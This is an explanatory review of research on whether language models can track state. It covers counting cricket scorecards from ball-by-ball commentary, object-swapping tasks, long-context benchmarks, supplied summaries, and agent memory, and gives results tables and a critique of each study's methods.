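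Together with the 52%, this result narrows down what went wrong in the single prompt. Gemini could read the deliveries, so most of its errors must have come from missing some, mixing up the players or adding incorrectly. The tuple method removes all three difficulties, but it also lets the model write about 7,500 tokens instead of 359, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the program from the benefit of the extra writing.

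With this method, Llama often wrote a running total (1, 2, 3, 4) when it was supposed to write a 1 for each ball faced. The program added these numbers up as separate events, so a batter who faced 14 balls would end up with 105. Upadhyay and colleagues count this as an error, and for their program it was, but a model keeping track of the state would also write a running total. Nobody seems to have checked whether Llama's totals were right. If they were, the same model that got 39% in a single prompt could count when it wrote down the intermediate totals.

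The scores for these methods are best cases, because the researchers reran failed replies until they got usable ones. With tuples, the reruns hardly affect Gemini's score, since it failed on only about 2% of first attempts. Llama failed on 48% and needed up to 15 rounds, so its score of 56% is weak evidence of how it would do in normal use.

### Unfamiliar names and obscured roles

A low score on masked commentary might also be due to the wording. Upadhyay and colleagues tested this by changing the text without changing the answers. They replaced the players' names with invented ones, so that "Muzarabani to Tamim, no run" became "Vinicius Alcaraz to Matt Ingebrigtsen, no run". They also tried placeholders ("Player3 to Player7, no run") and a paraphrase that hides who is bowling ("Between Tamim and Muzarabani: no run").

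| Model | Original | Invented names | Placeholders | Roles hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 58% | 53% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 43% | 41% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34% | 34% | 30% | 29% |

Using invented names lowered accuracy by at most 12 points, less than half of the smallest drop from removing the summary lines. Llama's and Qwen's scores barely changed. They should have fallen more if they had depended mainly on recognizing famous cricketers.

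Gemini improved with invented names, perhaps partly because it left out fewer batters. It omitted 8% of them from its original tables, but only 1% when the names were invented. If the scoring counts a missing batter's cells as wrong, Gemini's accuracy on the batters it did list rose only from about 57% to 59%. It is unclear why Gemini skipped real players, but some of its errors on the original text were omissions rather than counting mistakes.

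With invented names, GPT-4.1 lost 10 points of accuracy, but its RMSE barely changed, from 9.7 to 9.4. It got fewer figures exactly right without being further off on average. Memorized scores would produce this pattern, since they would give exact answers for some players and not help with the rest. With placeholders, its RMSE rose to 13.4, so "Player3" and "Player7" may also be harder to keep apart than real names.

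Hiding the roles is a less fair test. In the original, the bowler always comes before "to" and the batter after it. In the paraphrase, the model has to work out the roles from the description, such as when Tamim "presents his bat", or from other deliveries. In the first version of their paper, Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that such clues are not guaranteed for every delivery, so the change may remove information as well as a convenient pattern. In one innings, a model listed all four bowlers as batters and eight of the nine batters as bowlers. Confusing the roles like this would produce a bad table even if the model counted perfectly.

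In some tests, accuracy rose instead. On T20 innings in the first version, hiding the roles raised Gemini's accuracy on balls faced from 37% to 61% and on runs from 58% to 73%. There is no obvious reason why a more confusing text would help so much. The published paper is inconsistent about basketball, where the text gives a 21-point drop for Gemini with invented names but the table shows a three-point gain. The tests of wording show that no single cue explains the masked scores, but they are too erratic to support much more.

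### Memorized matches

Memorization can't explain why removing the summary lines lowers accuracy, since a model can draw on a memorized scorecard with or without them. But it affects the argument about tracking, because some of the figures a model gets right on masked commentary may come from memorized scorecards instead of the deliveries.

To measure this, Upadhyay and colleagues compared the models' results on older matches with their results on matches from January to May 2025. The models' training data ends between December 2023 and January 2025. Only GPT-4.1 did much worse on the batters' tables for the newer matches, scoring 12 points lower.

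The researchers point out that the two sets of matches may not be equally hard. All four models scored 5 to 9 points higher on the bowlers' tables for the newer matches, which suggests that those matches were easier. If the batters' tables were easier too, GPT-4.1 should have gained a few points on them. Its 12-point loss would then understate how much its score on the older matches depended on memory.

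The masked score therefore overstates GPT-4.1's ability to track a match. About 40% is a better estimate of what it can work out from the deliveries in a single prompt, which makes the case against its tracking stronger than the published 53% or 61% suggest. Gemini scored 60% on the newer matches and made smaller errors than on the older ones, so memory does not seem to have helped it much when it was given the commentary.

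### The effect of length alone

Input length is another possible reason for the low scores, even if a model finds every relevant line. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short problems that models could mostly solve. They also asked the models to recite the facts and the question word for word, to check that the models could still find them.

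Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them fell by 24%. Replacing the irrelevant text with blank spaces made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it. In the strictest version, the researchers blocked the model from attending to the irrelevant text, leaving the distance between the facts and the question as the only difference from the short problem.

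In one of their tasks, which is a little like reading a scorecard's worth of deliveries, the model is given the values of 50 variables and has to add up three of them. Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 62% with 7,500 blocked tokens in between, about the length of an average cricket input, and to 47% with 30,000.

The larger commercial models were much steadier. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 got every sum right even with 30,000 blank spaces. On school maths problems, GPT-4o lost 7 points with 7,500 spaces, while Gemini gained almost 8. There were exceptions, such as Anthropic's Claude, which lost 42 points on the multiple-choice questions with the same number of spaces. Du and colleagues did not test whether the commercial models could recite the facts, so the claim of near-perfect retrieval applies only to Llama and to Mistral 7B, the other small model they studied.

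Length cannot explain the fall in accuracy in the cricket experiment, because removing the summary lines makes the input slightly shorter. Length could explain some of the low scores on masked commentary, more plausibly for Llama and Qwen than for Gemini and GPT-4.1. But the comparison with Du and colleagues' tests is loose, because the Llama in the cricket tests is almost nine times larger than the one they used, and cricket commentary is not filler.

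Gemini gained 29 points when the commentary was split into two chunks. This gain more likely came from having fewer deliveries and players to deal with at a time, or from doing more hidden reasoning, than from the shorter text, since Gemini's predecessor had no trouble with sums across 7,500 or even 30,000 blank spaces.

Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They had the model recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt containing only those facts. This raised Mistral's accuracy on maths problems from 36% to 67% when the original input was about 26,000 tokens long. The long input had prevented the model from solving some problems it was able to solve, and the same may be true of a model that fails on a masked innings.

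### A model that copies may also be able to count

The opposite inference can also be wrong. Even if a conflict test proved that a model copied every dismissal line, that would not show that the model cannot count, because a model that can do both may well copy when the lines are present.

A score is evidence for state tracking to the extent that a model that can track would be more likely to get it than one that cannot:

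$$\frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{can track})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{cannot track})}$$

If the ratio is close to 1, the score is almost no evidence of how well the model counts. A program that copied the summary lines and read no deliveries would get roughly 82% of the batters' cells right in an innings with seven wickets down. A model that copies is therefore likely to score in the eighties whether it counts well or badly.

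Gemini and GPT-4.1 scored similarly with the summary lines (86% and 89%) and on masked commentary in a single prompt (52% and 53%). But when the researchers split the innings in two, Gemini scored 81% and GPT-4.1 scored 48%. A tester who had seen only their scores with the lines would have had no reason to expect this gap.

A low score with the summary lines present is also weak evidence about whether a model can reason over events. Leaving one number out of a list can make every later figure wrong, even if the model read every dismissal line correctly and could have counted the whole innings without the summary lines.

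## State tracking in tests beyond cricket

The cricket experiments tested models from 2024 and 2025. Other researchers have tested models on shuffled cups, invented stories, game transcripts and changes to computer code, in one case with models released in mid-2026. These tests show how well models track state when there is no total to copy. They can't show how much of a score comes from copying, because none of them compares scores with and without a stated total.

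### Three people swapping objects

Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, wrote three tasks that are easy for people. In one, HandSwap, one person holds an apple, another holds a banana and a third holds nothing, and then they trade. In one example, the model must say what person C holds after three swaps.

| Event | A | B | C |
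|---|---|---|---|
| Start | apple | banana | nothing |
| C swaps with B | apple | nothing | banana |
| A swaps with C | banana | nothing | apple |
| C swaps with A | apple | nothing | banana |

The prompt gives only the first row and the list of swaps. A model that copied C's starting state would answer "nothing", but the right answer is the banana.

Copying the starting state gives the right answer for A, who ends up with the apple again. To measure how often this happens, Rezaee and colleagues calculated a stateless baseline, the score of a program that ignores every update and answers from the starting state. It serves the same purpose as the cue-only baseline in cricket.

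They then varied the depth (the number of updates before the question) from zero to ten. These are the results for HandSwap on 50 sequences of swaps, when the prompt did not ask for reasoning.

| Model | No swaps | One | Two | Three to ten (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 62% | 45% | 32% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 58% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| Stateless baseline | 100% | 35% | 40% | 34% |

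The perfect scores with no swaps show that the models understood the question. With three or more swaps, GPT-3.5 and Llama did no better than a program that ignored every swap. These HandSwap results don't support Rezaee and colleagues' conclusion that models that fail at greater depths still track the state to some extent.

Matching the baseline does not prove that the models copied the starting state, because guessing among three options would also be right about a third of the time. A variant of another task, in which people swap places in a line, gives better evidence. The variant includes only questions whose answers have changed since the start, so copying the starting state always fails. The models that did well at low depths and badly at high ones lost the most accuracy on these questions, which suggests that some of their earlier right answers came from copying the starting state.

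The third task, about switches and lights, is easier than it looks because each switch turns certain lights on or off regardless of their current state. Only the last press that affects a room matters, so a model can look for that press and ignore the others, much as it can look for a bowler's last end-of-over block. Llama 3 70B got 68% right after ten presses, compared with 24% after ten swaps of hands.

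### Why written working helps

A language model produces one token at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network's layers. Each layer can build on the results of the layer before it, so a network with $L$ layers can carry out a chain of at most about $L$ dependent steps in one pass, however long the input is. If the model has to answer immediately, it must fit all the swaps into that pass. If it first writes $k$ tokens of working, each new pass can read what the earlier ones produced, and the chain can grow to about

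$$(k+1) \times L$$

steps. The text also serves as memory. Once the model has written "A apple, B nothing, C banana", it needs only that line and the next swap to write the next line. The theoretical work that Rezaee and colleagues review suggests that a Transformer can solve problems that have to be done in sequence if it can write as many intermediate steps as it needs.

When the prompt asked for reasoning, Llama 3 70B's average accuracy on three to ten swaps rose from 32% to 79%. GPT-3.5's rose from 32% to just 36%, because written steps help only if most of them are right. Llama got 62% right after ten swaps, which implies about 95% accuracy on each swap if no mistake were undone ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). At that rate, it would almost never get through 300 updates without an error.

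GPT-4o seems to have written out its working whether or not the prompt asked for it. Its replies got longer as the number of updates rose, with a correlation of 0.85 without the request and 0.91 with it. Its 99% is therefore not evidence that it could do the swaps in a single pass. The cricket prompt ruled out prose, which would have prevented GPT-4o from working this way.

The worked example in a prompt may also affect what a model writes. The HandSwap example shows who holds what only after all the swaps, while the lights example goes through the presses in order. With reasoning, the accuracy of Mistral's Mixtral model rose from 41% to 78% on problems with ten presses but fell from 42% to 38% on problems with ten swaps. The lights task is also easier in other ways, so the example may explain only part of this difference.

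Longer written reasoning could also help a model just by giving it more numbers to copy. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) examined this by giving models ready-made solutions in shorter and longer versions. When the solutions included the final answer, accuracy was almost perfect with both versions, as it would be if the models were copying. When the final answer was left out, the longer version helped more, so the models were benefiting from the reasoning itself. But the benefit depended on the subject, and on commonsense questions the longer version lowered accuracy for two of the four model families.

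### Cups, coins and code at greater lengths

Ten swaps fit in a short paragraph, but *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on six state-tracking tasks with inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The cups task resembles HandSwap on a much larger scale, with 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and a long list of swaps. The model has to say where the balls on one of the tables end up. The other tasks involve piles of coins, orders in a financial market, commands for training AI models, and two kinds of question about changes to computer code.

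The prompts omit the states that the model has to work out. In the market task, for example, they list the orders but not the resulting trades. In one of the code tasks, the model has to reproduce a few lines of the final file, and the questions cover only changed lines, so copying from the original file scores zero.

Early in the development of the coins task, additions and removals were equally likely, so the piles changed little and a model could do well by repeating the starting counts. Yen and colleagues then gave each pile its own chance of gaining or losing coins, which made the counts drift further. Repeating the starting counts still earns partial credit, because the score depends on how far off the answer is.

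The table shows average state-tracking scores for three commercial models and two versions of an open one, in standard deviations above or below the average for all models and lengths. Perfect answers on all six tasks would score about 2.13, based on the means and standard deviations that Yen and colleagues publish.

| Model | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 2.03 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
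| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.92 | 1.70 | 1.30 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.56 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, with reasoning | 0.97 | −0.23 | −0.48 | −0.62 | −0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, base version | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.09 | −0.06 | −0.20 |
| Simple baselines | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.32 | −0.36 | −0.40 |

At 8,000 tokens, slightly less than a one-day cricket innings, the three commercial models were almost perfect. Low scores on masked commentary in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what newer models can do at that length when they have room to reason. The tasks differ, though, because the cups question concerns one of a hundred tables, while a scorecard covers every player.

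By 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had all fallen well short of perfect scores. If the shortfall is the same on every task, it is about 25 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 39 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 47 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models were often no better than simple baselines on cups, coins and market orders, even though they did very well on recall tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, so these results probably understate what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

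Recall held up much better over the same range for many of the open models. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, scored 100% on recall at 8,000 tokens and 99% at 128,000, while its state-tracking score fell from 0.31 to −0.46, slightly below the baseline. One exception was Llama 3.1 70B, whose recall dropped from 98% at 64,000 tokens to 38% at 128,000, where the prompt and reply together can exceed the model's context window.

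As in cricket, the longer inputs also contain more updates, so the decline in state tracking is not an effect of length alone.

Scores also depend on the kind of update. When Yen and colleagues changed the coins task so that most updates were swaps between piles rather than additions and removals, scores fell by as much as half at the shorter lengths. Rezaee and colleagues found a similar difference in a task about people standing in a line. Models did better when each person moved a given number of steps than when two people swapped places, because the models could collect one person's moves and add them up in any order. A cricket scorecard is mostly sums, so by this measure it should be one of the easier things to track. The difficulty probably comes more from the number of players and deliveries.

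### Running out of room to reason

Qwen3.5-35B did better with reasoning than without it at 8,000 tokens, and worse at every greater length. Yen and colleagues allowed about 16,000 tokens for reasoning, and many models used them up by going through all the operations one at a time. One Qwen model's answer to a cups question broke off at item 817, in the middle of a swap. The model needed only the swaps on one table, so skipping the others would have saved most of those tokens.

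Raising the token limit did not solve the problem. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes improved the scores, but going from 16,000 to 32,000 made little difference.

Bertsch and colleagues found the same problem on *Oolong*. In the half of the test built from lists, one question might be whether spam outnumbers ordinary messages in a long list of texts. The prompt doesn't include the totals or the label of each message. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit before answering on 64% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. These counted as wrong.

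Other models declined to answer some questions. GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions at that length and got 44.5% of those right, which works out to about 37% of all questions. The newer GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of all questions. Its lower overall score mainly reflects how often it refused. Its higher accuracy on the questions it attempted doesn't prove that it counts better, because it may have attempted the easier ones. Testers can avoid mistaking refusals for miscounts by reporting unanswered questions separately.

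Bertsch and colleagues also gave four models the correct label for every item, and their scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. The models still had to find the relevant labels and count them, so the labels were not summary lines. As with Gemini on cricket, the main difficulty was combining the items rather than reading them.

### A story that never gives its subtotals

In all of these tests except the game transcripts in *Oolong*, the updates are easy to recognise. Pan and Williams (2025), in *Context Is Not Comprehension*, hid them in stories of about 10,000 tokens. Their benchmark, Verbose ListOps, starts from nested arithmetic such as

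$$\text{MAX}(\text{SUM}(2, 1),\ 4)$$

In the story version, an engineer records one crate of parts in the morning and two more later, and calls the total the "Daily Cell Intake". The Daily Cell Intake is then compared with four, and the larger number is kept. The story never states that the intake is three, so the model has to work this out and remember it.

One language model writes each passage and another checks it for leaked results. A script also searches for the result, written in digits or words, and a larger model checks the finished story. The final answer, four, appears in this example because the larger of two numbers is always one of the two. But nothing in the story identifies it as the answer, so it is not a summary line.

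Pan and Williams compared ten models on 1,000 stories and on the same problems written as bare expressions.

| Model | Bare expression | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 32% |

The prompts did not allow written step-by-step reasoning or outside tools, although reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro could still reason privately. GPT-4.1 could not, and it failed most of the bare expressions, so the story can't be the main cause of its low score. The first three models could easily do the arithmetic on its own, but the story made it hard because they had to recognise which numbers mattered and connect each name with the right subtotal.

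Some of the stories may also be faulty. Only programs and language models checked them, and an ambiguously described operation may not have a single right answer. Pan and Williams know the correct result of every step, so they could find the first mistake in a chain of reasoning, but they leave detailed error analysis to future work, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from losing track of subtotals and how much from misreading the prose.

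### What a test measures when the model can run code

A model that can run code doesn't have to count at all if the log has a regular format. It can read a few lines of cricket commentary, learn the pattern and write a program like this one:

```
for bowler, batter, outcome in deliveries:
    runs[batter] += runs_off_bat(outcome)
    if "wide" not in outcome:
        balls[batter] += 1
```

The program works equally well on 300 deliveries or 300,000. Upadhyay and colleagues produced their answer key in essentially the same way. This counts as state tracking because the totals depend on the deliveries.

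But a high score would then show that the model can write a correct program and handle exceptions such as wides. It would be weak evidence of how well the model can keep track of events itself. Yen and colleagues told models not to rely on code for this reason. They also point out that many real applications have less structured input. Letting the model use code still makes sense for someone who only wants a correct scorecard.

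Letting a model run code does not remove the extractive shortcut either. A program can search for "7 (5b 1x4 0x6)" as easily as it can add up deliveries, and on a raw feed the copying program is shorter. But the tester can quickly see from the code whether the totals come from the events or the dismissal lines, which would otherwise take a conflict test.

Irregular text is harder to handle this way. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that a model could label the items in their lists one by one and use a program to add them up. In the Dungeons & Dragons transcripts, however, players may discuss one spell for many turns or revise an event after it has happened, so it's not obvious where one event ends and the next begins. When Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and the ability to run code, it scored 16 points lower on one transcript and 18 points lower on two than when it just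 read the text. This agent could take only five steps and searched by keyword, so a better one might do well. But the result shows that code is of little use until the model has found the events.

### What happens when someone supplies a summary

In the cricket tests, the summary lines come from the website. In *Highlight-Then-Summarize*, Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a model write a summary and added it to the input. They asked Qwen3.5-Flash questions about documents that averaged about 15,000 tokens. Either Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Qwen itself, in a separate pass, wrote the summaries. The summarizing model was given the question but not the correct answer.

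| Input to Qwen3.5-Flash | Summary length (tokens) | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document only | – | 72.6% | – |
| Claude's summary only | 460 | 93.0% | +20.4 |
| Document and Claude's summary | 460 | 96.7% | +24.1 |
| Document and Qwen's short summary | 140 | 69.3% | −3.3 |
| Document and Qwen's medium summary | 600 | 77.8% | +5.2 |
| Document and Qwen's long summary | 1,040 | 85.9% | +13.3 |

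The experiment tests question answering, not state tracking, but it shows how much a short text can contribute to a score. With Claude's summary, Qwen did almost as well without the document as with it, so most of the 93% reflects how well Claude read the document. A summary written for a particular question may already contain the answer, as a summary line does.

The 3.3-point drop may amount to only three questions, which is too few to show that Qwen's short summary did any harm. The percentages that Xia and colleagues report for three groups of documents fit group sizes of 88, 89 and 23 questions. If those are the sizes, Qwen got 150 of the 200 questions right from the document alone and 147 with its short summary added. That is a drop of 1.5 points, but the reported figure is larger because the average gives the group of 23 as much weight as the others. By comparison, Claude's summary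 added 44 correct answers and Qwen's long summary added 24.

The quality of a summary clearly matters, but the experiment doesn't separate quality from length. Claude's summary helped more than Qwen's longest, though it was less than half as long, so length can't be the whole explanation. Among Qwen's summaries, the longer ones helped more, perhaps because the shortest couldn't fit the necessary facts.

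A false summary would be a better test of how much a model relies on summaries when it also has the document. Xia and colleagues did not include one, but they describe a similar case. They had trained a model to write evidence and a summary before it answers. When asked about a novel, the model found a relevant passage but added a judgement by prize judges that the passage did not contain. It repeated the claim in its summary and then chose the wrong answer. The same model without this training had chosen the right one.

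They also note that their method is less suited to tasks that need information from throughout a text. Producing a full scorecard is an extreme example, because nearly every delivery affects it and a summary of a few hundred tokens would have to be the scorecard itself.

### When a stored value is enough

An agent that follows a match for several hours may not be able to keep the whole commentary in view. It then has to decide what to save. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, define the minimum it needs by looking at what it may have to answer later. Two histories can share the same saved record if every possible later question has the same answer after both. If the possible histories fall into $N$ such groups, the agent needs at least

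$$\log_2 N$$

bits of information about the past.

Suppose that Khan scores 0, 4, 1 and 2 in one match and 1, 4, 2 and 0 in another. Both give him 7 runs off 4 balls with one four. An agent that only has to produce the scorecard can save these totals and discard the deliveries. An agent that may have to report what Khan scored off his third ball must save the deliveries or be able to reread the log, because the answer is 1 in the first match and 2 in the second.

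Mehrotra and colleagues built some tasks that require little memory and others that require more. To find the largest number in a sequence, an agent needs to store only the largest so far. In another task, each step adds a new number to two of the previous 16 results, and the agent must keep all 16 because it learns which two to use only when the step arrives. With values from 0 to 9,999, one result takes about 13.3 bits and 16 take about 212.6.

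In a third task, the agent had to recall earlier results but could keep only some of the ones it might need. When the required result was missing, the four models tested averaged 11% accuracy. Supplying that result raised their accuracy to 100%, while supplying an irrelevant value of the same length lowered it to 0%. The missing information therefore caused the errors. The 100% accuracy is not evidence of counting, because the agent only had to repeat the value it was given.

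Even with enough storage, accuracy depended on which results the memory system kept. In the task that requires 16 earlier results, agents with room for exactly 16 got 93% of the steps right when they kept the most recent ones, but 41% when the system discarded whichever result had gone unused the longest.

A stored value can also be wrong. In one 64-step run, Mehrotra and colleagues counted 19 errors at steps where a result was missing and another 26 where the agent did the sum correctly but started from an earlier wrong result. Similarly, if an agent saves Khan's cricket total as 9 instead of 7, every later total for him will be two runs too high until the agent recounts from the deliveries.

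In 88 trials, an agent had to recover a missing result by reading the earlier results that the missing one depended on. It succeeded in 69 trials, each time with the fewest possible reads, and stopped reading too soon in the other 19.

Records of real software work suggest the same conclusion. In 4,987 attempts to fix bugs, agents in failed runs were less likely than those in successful runs to return to relevant files as the distance in the log grew. The gap widened by about 5% with each doubling of the distance. Harder bugs could explain both the failures and the missed rereading, so this evidence is weaker than that from the controlled trials.
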